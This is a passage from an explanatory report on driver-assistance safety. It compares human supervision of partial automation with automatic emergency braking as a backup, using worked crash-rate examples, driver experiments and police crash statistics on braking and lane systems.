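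When software drives and a person backs it up, the crash rate is the software's error rate times the chance that the person fails to catch an error. If Pratt was right that better software leaves the driver less prepared to take over, improving the software lowers its error rate but raises the chance that the driver misses an error.

In an invented example, the software makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver catches 90% of them, which leaves one crash per million miles. An improved version makes only 2 errors per million miles, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only 40% of them. The car now crashes 1.2 times per million miles, 20% more often than before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

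Koopman and Osyk likewise argue that supervising a test car becomes harder as its software matures, so a company can't show that its tests are safe by pointing to a falling failure rate alone. It also has to show how well its supervisors handle failures that occur at that rate.

Declining vigilance doesn't always lead to more crashes, however. Halving the software's errors reduces crashes unless the person's chance of a miss more than doubles. The table compares two invented drivers, both of whom catch 90% of errors when the software makes 10 per million miles:

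| Software errors per million miles | Caught if vigilance falls steeply | Crashes per million miles | Caught if vigilance falls gently | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 1.5 | 82% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 | 65% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 | 30% | 0.35 |

Both drivers pay less attention as the software improves, but only the first has more crashes as a result, and only for a while. Her chance of missing an error can't go above 100%, so once she misses most errors, it can't rise much further, and additional improvements to the software are almost entirely beneficial.

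Human backup can therefore be the safer design. The driver with AEB at the start of this section had 1.0 crash per million miles. Software that makes 0.5 dangerous errors per million miles would crash less often than that with either supervisor, even if the supervisor caught none of the errors. The case against human backup is strongest for software that is reliable enough for people to stop paying attention but still needs them to catch its errors. Experiments and crash data are needed to determine how wide that range is and whether cars on sale today fall inside it.

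MITRE (2021) goes further and suggests that systems relying on a person as fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. Adding a supervisor can't make the same software more dangerous unless she sometimes makes things worse by taking over. But the claim could easily be true when the software differs, because a company that can't count on a supervisor has to make its software much better before putting it on the road.

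### Testing the asymmetry

In the worked example, the driver catches 90% of dangerous errors with the first version of the software and 40% with the second, but her experience of those errors is unlikely to be the reason for the difference. If she covers 10,000 miles a year with the software always on, she would meet a dangerous error about once in ten years with the first version and once in fifty with the second, so she could hardly tell the versions apart that way. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a computer checking X-rays misses cancers so rarely that the human readers may not notice when it improves, and so may not change how they work.

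The driver's vigilance is more likely to depend on faults she sees often, such as late braking or wandering within the lane, or on the software's reputation. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* likewise attributes complacency to drivers' perception that the system has become more reliable. If engineers remove the small, visible faults faster than the dangerous ones, the car will feel safer than it is. The asymmetry probably applies most directly to people supervising immature test cars, who see failures often enough to notice when they become rarer.

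By the same formula, if drivers came to rely on AEB and made more errors, it would stop being a net benefit once their errors had grown by a factor of 1/*m*. If AEB misses a quarter of their errors, drivers would have to make four times as many to cancel its benefit. If it misses 91%, as the pedestrian figure suggests, a 10% increase would be enough. So drivers' reliance on AEB is most worrying for the crashes it is worst at preventing. Drivers do have less opportunity to learn to rely on AEB than on partial automation, because AEB hardly ever acts, whereas they see partial automation working every minute.

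The claim that AEB's chance of a miss doesn't depend on the driver holds in any particular situation, but not necessarily on average, because the mix of errors can change. Software engineers face the same difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging two programs makes each more reliable but may also make them less diverse, leaving both with the same hard cases.

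Suppose that the driver in the low-sun example becomes more attentive and halves her errors in clear conditions, but does no better in glare. She now makes 24% fewer errors, but AEB misses 57% of them instead of 46%, because a larger share of them now happen in glare. Double failures therefore fall by only about 5%. As long as AEB's performance within each situation doesn't change, a driver who improves in some situations and gets worse in none can't end up with more crashes. There is no such guarantee when the software improves and a person supervises it, so this part of the asymmetry between the two designs remains.

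In a car with partial automation, AEB can serve as a second backup after the driver, but it may share a radar or camera with the automation. Suppose half of the errors that get past the driver began with the failure of a shared sensor, and AEB misses 95% of those and 20% of the rest. AEB then misses 57.5% overall, nearly three times as many as if it had separate sensors and missed 20% of all the errors.

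Other safety systems have had this problem too. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in North America, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes this kind of dependence in a model of automated cars. In some runs, the driving software has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when perception has failed, compared with one in 100,000 or one in a million when perception has detected the hazard in time. The higher rate does limited harm in the model because the assumed perception failures are rare. This is less reassuring for a backup such as AEB, which has to act only after something has already gone wrong, when a failed sensor is much more likely than on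 an ordinary mile.

### Why AEB has to act late

Littlewood and colleagues use the example of a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. A car with AEB has the same arrangement, since either the driver or the software can apply the brakes. Missed dangers become rarer because both have to fail, but needless braking becomes more common because a mistake by either one can cause it.

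Needless braking is hard to avoid because real emergencies are so rare. A study published by NHTSA followed 150 trucks with collision warnings and AEB over more than 3 million miles. The researchers found no rear-end crash of the kind the systems are meant to prevent, and they sampled 6,000 of the systems' activations. Many of the alerts for stationary objects were false, some of them caused by overpasses and overhead signs. Some of the other activations may well have prevented a crash, but surely not thousands of them did.

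Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, explained why even a sensitive system with few false alarms has this problem. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the situations that look like an approaching collision would really become one without help. The system responds to a fraction *d* of these real dangers and wrongly responds to a fraction *f* of the harmless situations. By Bayes' rule, the share of its interventions that are justified is

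*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* is tiny, harmless situations cause most of the braking even when *f* is small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a million miles a driver meets four real dangers and 10,000 harmless situations that look as if a collision is three seconds away, such as someone turning off the road or a parked car on the outside of a bend. A system that responds to 75% of the real dangers and 1% of the harmless situations will brake for 3 real dangers and 100 harmless situations.

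The system can improve these odds by waiting. By one second before the predicted impact, most of the harmless situations have resolved themselves:

| When the system decides | Real dangers | Harmless situations left | Justified braking | False activations | Share justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds before impact | 4 | 10,000 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 second before impact | 4 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 60% |

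Waiting two seconds before intervening cuts false activations as much as making the system fifty times better at recognising harmless situations. But the delay means that some of the 3 justified interventions per million miles will only soften a crash instead of preventing it. Requiring a camera to confirm what the radar has found also reduces false activations, but then a failure of either sensor can cause a miss, which is a serious drawback in glare.

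A warning can come earlier than braking because a false warning does less harm. But Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off for collision warnings: an earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary alerts make drivers trust the system less. A driver who stops responding to warnings loses part of her backup, and she loses the rest if she switches the whole system off.

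False braking could also cause crashes, most obviously by getting the car hit from behind. MITRE (2025) compared how often cars with and without AEB were hit from behind per mile. Cars with AEB had similar or lower rates, so false braking doesn't seem to cause enough of these crashes to noticeably raise the rate. But that result applies to systems already on the road, not to those that will have to brake earlier to meet the new US standard.

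## Experiments with drivers in simulators and on test tracks

Partial automation makes dangerous errors too rarely for anyone to observe many drivers responding to them on the road. Researchers can instead stage an error in a simulator or on a closed track and record whether the driver catches it.

### What supervising drivers do when the software fails

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments that Volvo ran with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a bag of rubbish or a stationary inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The supervised car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

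Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The researchers had told all the drivers to intervene whenever necessary, giving objects in the lane as an example, and drivers who looked away for too long got a reminder. The drivers also had enough time to stop, since the object came into full view about 60 metres away and a driver who brakes hard within a second at 70 km/h needs only about 40 metres to stop.

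Most of the drivers who crashed seem to have been waiting for the car to act. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected it to. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object crashed. But they gave those ratings after the event, and drivers who have just hit a bag they were looking at have a reason to say they trusted the car. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

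In the crash formula, these supervisors' chance of a miss, *m*, was about 0.28. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.19 to 0.39. Every driver was supervising, so we can't tell from this result how many unaided drivers would have hit the same object.

A newer study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), does compare supervising with driving. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people each drove through a town at 30 mph, twice by hand and twice with software steering and controlling the speed. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. The danger became real in half of these events, and in the rest the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

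Supervising drivers generally looked at the hazards as early as people driving by hand, but they acted later. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, people driving by hand began to brake or steer about 0.6 seconds before the danger became real, while supervisors began 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car covers 13 metres in that one-second delay. The delay was also about a second for the turning car, and 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right.

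The researchers had told the supervisors that the software could not detect any hazards, so misplaced trust is a poor explanation for the delay. The supervisors may have waited because they had also been asked to keep the automation on as much as possible. People driving by hand were more likely to react to pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb, so they reacted earlier partly because they responded to dangers that never materialised. Easing off the accelerator takes a driver almost no effort, whereas a supervisor has to take over from the software and then switch it back on.

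Experiments also give some support to the claim that better software makes for worse supervisors. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites work by Radlmayr and colleagues that compared automation that was 100% reliable with automation that was 50% reliable. When they had to take over, drivers used to the perfect system braked later, with less time left before a collision. This fits the claim, but drivers can notice the difference between 50% and 100% reliability far more easily than the difference between one dangerous error in ten years and one in fifty.

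### Both designs in one simulator

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, compared the two designs directly. They had 91 students use a desktop simulator for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised software that steered and controlled speed, some drove with software as backup, and some drove with no help. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the supervised software drove straight at both.

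The backup in this experiment was software that monitored the driver with an eye tracker, rather than AEB. When the driver looked away for too long, it steered to the middle of the lane and slowed down. One version did this every time, while a more selective version did it only if it also predicted a collision or departure from the road. The researchers cite Toyota's Guardian as a precedent for the selective version.

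Supervisors looked away from the road 75% of the time, compared with 54% for drivers with a backup and 53% for drivers with no help. They also failed to respond to the obstacles in 16 of 52 cases (31%), which Cabrall and colleagues compare with 3 of 102 (3%) among drivers with a backup.

That comparison flatters the backup. For supervisors, the researchers counted everyone who neither steered nor braked. For drivers with a backup, they counted only those who hit an obstacle and whom the experimenter had seen making no attempt to avoid it. The collision figures look very different:

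| Group | Hit the fallen tree | Hit the motorcycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup whenever the driver looked away | 10 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| Backup only if a danger was also predicted | 20 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| No help | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The researchers attribute 18 of the 45 collisions that happened with a backup to malfunctions in their system. In another 19, the driver saw the obstacle and tried to avoid it but couldn't regain control from the software. A commercial system should malfunction less often, but those 19 collisions also show a problem with when the driver can override the software. A backup that takes over because the driver isn't looking needs to return control as soon as she looks up and acts, and this one did so only after she had been looking at the road for four seconds.

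The study therefore supports the claim that people who drive stay more attentive than people who supervise, but it doesn't show that this machine backup made them safer. The researchers judged the selective version safe mainly because drivers spent no more time off the road with it, although it had twice the collision rate at the fallen tree.

Their results on keeping hands on the wheel also differ from Volvo's. Of the 13 supervisors with no hands on the wheel, 10 did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Two in each group did nothing about the motorcycle. Holding the wheel didn't help Volvo's drivers, who had been warned that the software could fail, but it may help people who don't yet know that.

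### Whether drivers take more risks with a backup

Cabrall and colleagues also tested whether people rely on a backup when they know about it. Half of the drivers with a backup saw a display showing when it was in control, and the other half were led to believe that they were driving an ordinary car. Drivers with the display looked away 53% of the time, not meaningfully different from 55% for those without it. But they had only a few minutes with the backup, which is very little time to learn to rely on it.

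Other experiments did find that drivers took more risks. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues (2017), described by de Winter and colleagues, people averaged 113 km/h when the steering wheel guided them along the lane and 106 km/h without guidance. At the higher speed, a car needs about 15% more distance to brake. The drivers gave up part of the added safety by going faster, much as ships' crews did when they got radar in the mid-twentieth century. Melman's group prevented the speeding by weakening the guidance as the car went faster.

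Drivers felt that guidance continuously, however. They have less to get used to when a backup steers only if the car strays too far. Cabrall and colleagues cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) in which such occasional steering avoided the complacency that followed continuous support. If so, AEB and lane-keeping assistance should cause less risk-taking than a system like Guardian that nudges the driver early and often. Broad's observation that people with continuous help deliberately drove at the edge of safety is consistent with this, although he didn't measure that behavior.

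### Shared control or traded control

Engineers usually frame the choice as one between shared and traded control. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank defined shared control as a person and a computer working on the same task at the same time, and traded control as the two taking turns. By these definitions, AEB and partial automation are both traded control, although the machine is the backup in AEB and the primary driver in partial automation. Guardian's blending is shared control, as is a steering wheel that pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver holds it and can push back.

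In a paper that De Winter and colleagues wrote as a debate, Abbink argues for shared control through the steering wheel because the driver keeps steering and can feel what the software is about to do. He relies partly on a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over to the automation went off.

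De Winter replies that a total failure just before a bend is rare, and that shared steering does little the rest of the time. In one study, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with it and 8.7 without it. It also leads to struggles over the wheel when the driver wants to change lanes and the software steers to stay in the lane.

De Winter's best evidence is about emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) tested software meant to steer around a pedestrian in a simulator. It sometimes steered correctly, sometimes did nothing and sometimes steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver couldn't interfere. With shared control, the driver and the software both turned the wheel, and drivers sometimes prevented the software from avoiding a collision. De Winter calculates that if the software were right in 99% of emergencies,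 there would be 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with traded control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

This calculation leaves out false activations because it starts with 1,000 real emergencies. De Winter's figures imply that every wrong swerve ended in a collision when the wheel was disconnected, but drivers who shared the wheel could correct some of them. Traded control prevents 45 more collisions per 1,000 emergencies than strong guidance does, so 45 or more needless swerves into traffic over the same period would cancel its advantage. Needless braking is usually less dangerous than needless swerving, so a designer can justify giving the machine more authority over the brakes than over the steering.

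Abbink would leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) out of the argument because it acts only at the last moment, and nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts AEB to stop the car. De Winter objects that this excludes the most successful example of traded control. Both have a point, since AEB shows that a machine can safely take over from a person but doesn't show that the reverse is safe.

Petermeijer, the third author, proposes that the answer depends on the environment. Traded control suits simple roads and software that can give plenty of notice before handing over, such as a Mercedes system that gives ten seconds. Shared control suits more complicated traffic, where failures come without warning. Traded control also suits AEB because it is fairly easy to tell that a crash is imminent and that braking is the right response. This proposal is sensible, but the curves that illustrate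 it are hypothetical, as the authors acknowledge.

Few experiments have directly compared shared and traded control. Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) did so on a test track, using the same software in both conditions to guide a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, the software switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, it stayed on while drivers steered away, and they felt it pushing back. Drivers preferred shared control. The experiment measured drivers' behaviour and preferences in one manoeuvre, not crashes.

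### The survey on cooperative steering

Ford and Nissan already sell partial automation that stays on when the driver steers within the lane, a design the IIHS calls cooperative steering. When the IIHS ran its survey, Tesla's and General Motors' systems stopped centering the car as soon as the driver steered. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports what 1,260 regular users of the four makes' systems said they would do in three highway situations. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) gives the full study.

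Each person watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of the make they owned. On an empty road, owners of the two kinds of system gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off when the car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. They were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the situation.

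Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. But most respondents believed that their own system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. If Mueller is right, the annoyance must have changed drivers' habits without their learning that steering switches the system off.

A survey can't establish that the steering design caused the difference, because owners chose their cars, and different people choose different makes. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* found in an earlier survey that most owners using General Motors' system were men and over 50, Tesla's tended to be younger, and Nissan's were more evenly mixed. The makes also differ in their warnings, their advertising and the names of their systems; "ProPILOT Assist" sounds more like a helper than "Autopilot" does.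 Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but with only two makes using each steering design, they can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of everything else those makes have in common.

People were also answering about hypothetical behavior, and Volvo's drivers had exact instructions. In a better test, researchers would lend people the same model of car, turn on cooperative steering for a random half, and record how everyone uses the steering wheel over several months.

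### From the laboratory to the road

A staged failure can provide an estimate of *m* but not of *e*, the primary's error rate, so it can't be used on its own to predict how often a system would crash. If *m* is 28%, as in Volvo's experiment, software that made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles would crash 28 times per million miles, and software that made one every million miles would crash 0.28 times.

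The laboratory figure for *m* could also be too high or too low. A crash in a simulator hurts no one, and some experiments encourage people to look away. *Adaptive automation*, a study of software that took over from distracted drivers, had no obstacles or other road users and gave participants feedback on their score in the distracting task. Such conditions probably make people seem less attentive than they are. But participants also expect something to happen, and they learn fast when it does, whereas drivers on the road rarely get such a reminder. In Cabrall's experiment, the share of hands-off supervisors who did nothing fell from 77% at the first obstacle to 15% a minute later.

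A driver supervising the software may still see many lesser faults, however. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a road test by the American motoring organisation, recorded a notable event every 9 minutes in heavy traffic, most often a poor response to another car cutting in. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events, or about once every 11 minutes. That much practice might keep a supervisor more alert than half an hour of smooth driving on a test track. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that over a month on real roads, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's partial automation than while driving unassisted. Supervisors' tendency to do other things is therefore not limited to experiments.

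Differences between groups in the same experiment are usually better evidence than the rates themselves, because every group faces the same artificial conditions. These differences are less useful for judging whether drivers come to rely on AEB, because that would take far longer than the three minutes or half an hour that these experiments last.

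## Police crash records on automatic braking and lane systems

A prevented crash leaves no police report, so researchers have to use the crashes that still happen to estimate how many automatic emergency braking (AEB) has prevented. In the United States, they can match the vehicle identification numbers in police reports with carmakers' records of each vehicle's original equipment, then compare cars that have a system with cars that don't.

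### Quasi-induced exposure

A fair comparison has to account for how much the cars are driven, but police reports don't give mileage. Most researchers therefore use a method called quasi-induced exposure, in which one kind of crash stands in for mileage. When a car stopped at a red light is hit from behind, there is usually little that the driver or the car's AEB, which monitors the road ahead, could have done to prevent it. Such crashes are likely to happen more often the more a car is driven in traffic, so the number of them in a group of cars roughly measures the group's exposure to traffic.

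Here is an invented example:

| Cars | Hit the vehicle ahead | Were hit from behind | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AEB | 510 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Without AEB | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.51, so AEB has reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. If there were twice as many cars with AEB on the road, both of their crash counts would double and the result would stay the same.

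Quasi-induced exposure assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. Carmakers and the regulator NHTSA have tested this assumption through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which the non-profit MITRE runs. Their *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used mileage for 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile, cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars without it. Quasi-induced exposure gave a 48% reduction for the same models.

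Cars with AEB were also hit from behind 6% less often per mile. Because the method uses these crashes as a stand-in for mileage, it would slightly underestimate the benefit. If AEB halves crashes into the vehicle ahead, the ratio becomes 0.50/0.94, or 0.53, and the apparent reduction is 47% instead of 50%.

A harder assumption to test is that people with and without AEB drive in the same way. Someone who habitually follows too closely will hit more cars but won't be hit more often. If careful drivers were more likely to buy AEB when it was an optional extra, the method would attribute some of the effect of their care to the system. Researchers adjust for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit and other details in police reports, but those reports don't record how closely someone usually follows.

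These adjustments can change the answer a great deal. MITRE's January 2025 study, the source of the pedestrian figure used earlier, covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police-reported crashes in 16 states. The table compares the reductions implied by the raw counts that MITRE published with its adjusted estimates:

| System | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction in raw counts | Adjusted estimate |
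| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and others outside cars | 26% | 9% |
| Lane-departure warning only | Running off the road | 8% | 2% |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | Running off the road | 32% | 5% |
| Warning, lane-keeping assistance and lane centering | Running off the road | 40% | 4% |

The raw figures are higher partly because cars with these systems tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. The two effects are hard to separate because almost every new car now has AEB. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the share rose from 4% in model year 2015 to 94% in model year 2023. MITRE therefore measured how crash risk changed between model years 2015 and 2019 among cars without each system, and assumed the same trend continued through 2023.

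A moderate error in that assumption would not overturn the estimate for AEB. The estimates for lane systems are much more sensitive to error, because the adjustments remove most of the apparent benefit, and a small mistake in them could double what remains or eliminate it.

### Rear-end crashes

MITRE's estimate of 49% for AEB has a narrow range of statistical uncertainty, from 48% to 50%. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published that November, used the same data to estimate the effect on crashes of different severity:

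| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

AEB probably reduces injury crashes more than crashes overall because it also softens crashes it fails to prevent. The car in the earlier example that hit a stopped vehicle at 27 km/h instead of 72 would still appear in the crash statistics, but perhaps with nobody hurt. PARTS couldn't tell how much of the reduction in injury crashes came from softer impacts and how much from prevented crashes.

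In nearly 90% of the crashes labelled "moderate or worse", police had classed the worst injury as only "suspected minor". The benefit is smaller for fatal and serious crashes, which the researchers suggest may more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, but a reduction of about two-fifths in the worst rear-end crashes is still large.

In May 2026, UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, reported that AEB reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57%. PARTS found 55% using the same definition of injury. UMTRI's study covered about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024, matched to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. GM supplied the equipment records, but UMTRI did the analysis independently. The agreement between the two groups makes a mistake in either one's data less likely, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in quasi-induced exposure,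 the method both used.

AEB also seems to be improving. MITRE found that it prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The figure for the newest cars depends on an assumed trend among cars without AEB, so the true improvement could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Much of AEB's benefit seems to come from the braking itself. Every car with AEB in these studies also had a collision warning, so the estimates cover both. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, an earlier PARTS analysis by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, also covers cars with only the warning. The warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16%, compared with 49% for warning and braking together. If the warning works equally well in both groups of cars, then out of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen with neither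 system, the warning prevents 16 and braking prevents another 33.

The experiments were too short to show whether drivers come to rely on AEB, but these figures offer some evidence. Police records capture the combined effect of AEB's misses and any change in how people drive. For example, if AEB missed 40% of drivers' dangerous errors, but drivers who had it made 27% more of them, they would have 0.40 × 1.27 = 0.51 times as many crashes as drivers without it, which matches the observed figure. The records are therefore compatible with some reliance on AEB, but if the comparison is fair, any reliance has offset only part of the benefit.

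Drivers get little chance to learn from crashes that AEB prevents. In the mileage data, cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead in a police-reported crash about once every 4.5 million miles, or once in about 450 years at 10,000 miles a year. Drivers may notice AEB braking more often, since it can also act in minor incidents and false alarms, but they will rarely find out whether it prevented a serious crash.

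### Where AEB prevents fewer crashes

The probability argument for machine backup depends on whether AEB fails in the same situations as the driver. Aukema and colleagues estimated how well it prevented rear-end crashes in different conditions:

| Condition | Reduction with AEB |
| --- | --- |
| Daylight | 50% |
| Dark | 42% |
| Dry road | 49% |
| Wet road | 44% |
| Straight road | 50% |
| Curved road | 34% |
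| Speed limit of 25 to 34 mph | 44% |
| Speed limit below 25 mph | 24% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 34% |

AEB is weaker in several conditions that are also hard for drivers, so AEB and driver failures are probably correlated to some extent. The correlation looks mild for darkness. AEB fails to prevent 58% of rear-end crashes at night and 50% by day, a much smaller difference than in the invented low-sun example, where its failure rate rose from 10% to 80%. Curves are a bigger problem than darkness, perhaps because the sensors are less reliable at identifying the vehicle ahead.

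The theoretical case for AEB rests partly on the claim that a machine backup doesn't depend on the driver, so it should work equally well for attentive and inattentive drivers. MITRE found no sign that AEB's effect differed when police had recorded the driver as distracted. That is consistent with the claim, but police often don't know whether a driver was distracted, and MITRE deliberately used a statistical test that required strong evidence to declare a difference.

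The reduction falls to 34% for drivers aged 75 and over, and nobody has established why. Aukema and colleagues suggest that older drivers might use the system less, drive differently or have different kinds of crashes. If AEB sometimes depends on how quickly the driver reacts to its warning, it isn't entirely independent of the driver.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for weak spots in another way. If AEB works badly on ice, cars with AEB should make up a larger share of rear-end crashes on ice than of rear-end crashes in general. The researchers found this pattern on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. They stress that this doesn't measure effectiveness directly, but it points to the same problems with curves and age as the earlier results.

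Police records provide less evidence about how well AEB works at high speeds. AEB appears to perform worst on roads with low speed limits, although many systems don't operate at very low speeds and police are less likely to record minor collisions. Speed limits are also a poor guide to how fast cars were going, since many motorway rear-end crashes happen in slow traffic. The smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes is consistent with the argument that AEB often brakes too late at high speed, but doesn't prove it.

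### Pedestrians

Evidence that AEB prevents crashes with pedestrians has taken longer to appear. Aukema and colleagues couldn't detect any effect. With almost three times as much data, MITRE estimated a 9% reduction (confidence interval 3% to 14%). PARTS's analysis of injuries estimated reductions of 8.5% overall and 10% for fatal or serious crashes. UMTRI found that GM's system reduced injury crashes with pedestrians by 35%.

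Crash severity can't explain this gap, because both analyses included every crash with at least a possible injury. PARTS also counted collisions with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, which may explain part of the gap, since a system designed to recognise pedestrians may fail to detect them. It can't explain the whole gap, because even if the braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 35% and did nothing for anyone else, these other road users would have to account for about three-quarters of the crashes to bring the average down to 9%.

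The rest of the difference probably comes from differences in the cars and the analysis. UMTRI studied one company's vehicles from 2020 onwards, whereas PARTS averaged nine companies' vehicles going back to 2015, including early systems that may have been much worse. PARTS got higher estimates for newer cars, but there were too few crashes to establish that the improvement was real. The PARTS estimate is also sensitive to the adjustment for newer cars, which lowered it from 26% to 9%.

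Separate results for each carmaker would help, but PARTS publishes only pooled figures because competing companies agreed to share their data on that condition. For now, 9% is the better estimate for the mix of cars that PARTS studied and 35% for recent GM vehicles, but neither figure should be applied to every new car.

### Lane-keeping assistance and lane centering

AEB's success doesn't extend to every machine backup. PARTS estimated how much three combinations of lane systems reduced crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

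| Systems in the car | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-departure warning only | 2% (−0.5% to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7% to 9.4%) |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 9.2% (5.1% to 13.2%) |
| Warning, lane-keeping assistance and lane centering | 4.4% (1.3% to 7.4%) | 10.6% (4.9% to 15.9%) |

The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Lane-keeping assistance seems to help modestly. UMTRI's figure for injury crashes in GM vehicles was slightly higher, at 14%. The estimates have shrunk as the data have grown. Aukema and colleagues had earlier found reductions of 8% with lane-keeping assistance and 9% when lane centering was added.

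Cars with both lane centering and lane-keeping assistance did slightly worse for all crashes and slightly better for injury crashes than cars with lane-keeping assistance alone, but both differences were well within the margin of error. If lane centering's continuous steering prevented many more crashes than occasional correction, the cars with both should have done clearly better. Only the cars with lane centering had a statistically significant reduction in fatal or serious crashes, of 12%, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 21.2%.

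So continuous steering added no clear gain. But because most drivers use partial automation only occasionally, a moderate benefit or harm could easily go undetected in these records. To isolate the effect of partial automation more directly, insurance researchers have compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without it.

MITRE found that cars with all three systems had the smallest reduction in crashes on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers probably use lane centering most. MITRE called its speed-limit results unintuitive, and PARTS's later analysis found no significant difference by speed limit. The result therefore justifies a closer look at fast roads but does not show that lane centering causes crashes there.

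Quasi-induced exposure is also less suitable for lane systems than for AEB. Cars tend to run off rural roads with high speed limits and to be hit from behind in traffic. A rural driver and a city driver who cover the same distance will therefore have different ratios of road departures to rear impacts, even if their cars have the same equipment. PARTS's mileage data can't establish whether lane systems reduce crashes, because they gave a reduction of 13% with an interval from a 40% decrease to a 25% increase.

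Still, these records contain no evidence that lane systems come close to matching AEB. When AEB stops the car, the immediate danger is usually over, but after a brief steering correction the car is still travelling at the same speed and the driver may still be drowsy or drunk. Lane software also has to find lane markings that may be faded or covered in snow, and work out whether the driver means to cross them.

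UMTRI found that GM's reversing systems, which include automatic braking, cameras and alerts, reduced reversing crashes by 86%. At 5 km/h, a car braking hard can stop in about 11 centimetres, so the software can delay braking until a collision is nearly certain and still prevent it. The cameras and alerts also help drivers avoid mistakes, so automatic braking does not account for the entire reduction.

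### Drivers who switch the systems off

All of these estimates compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver has left it on. This matters little for AEB, which most drivers leave on, but Aukema and colleagues cite research suggesting that lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance may be switched off half the time.

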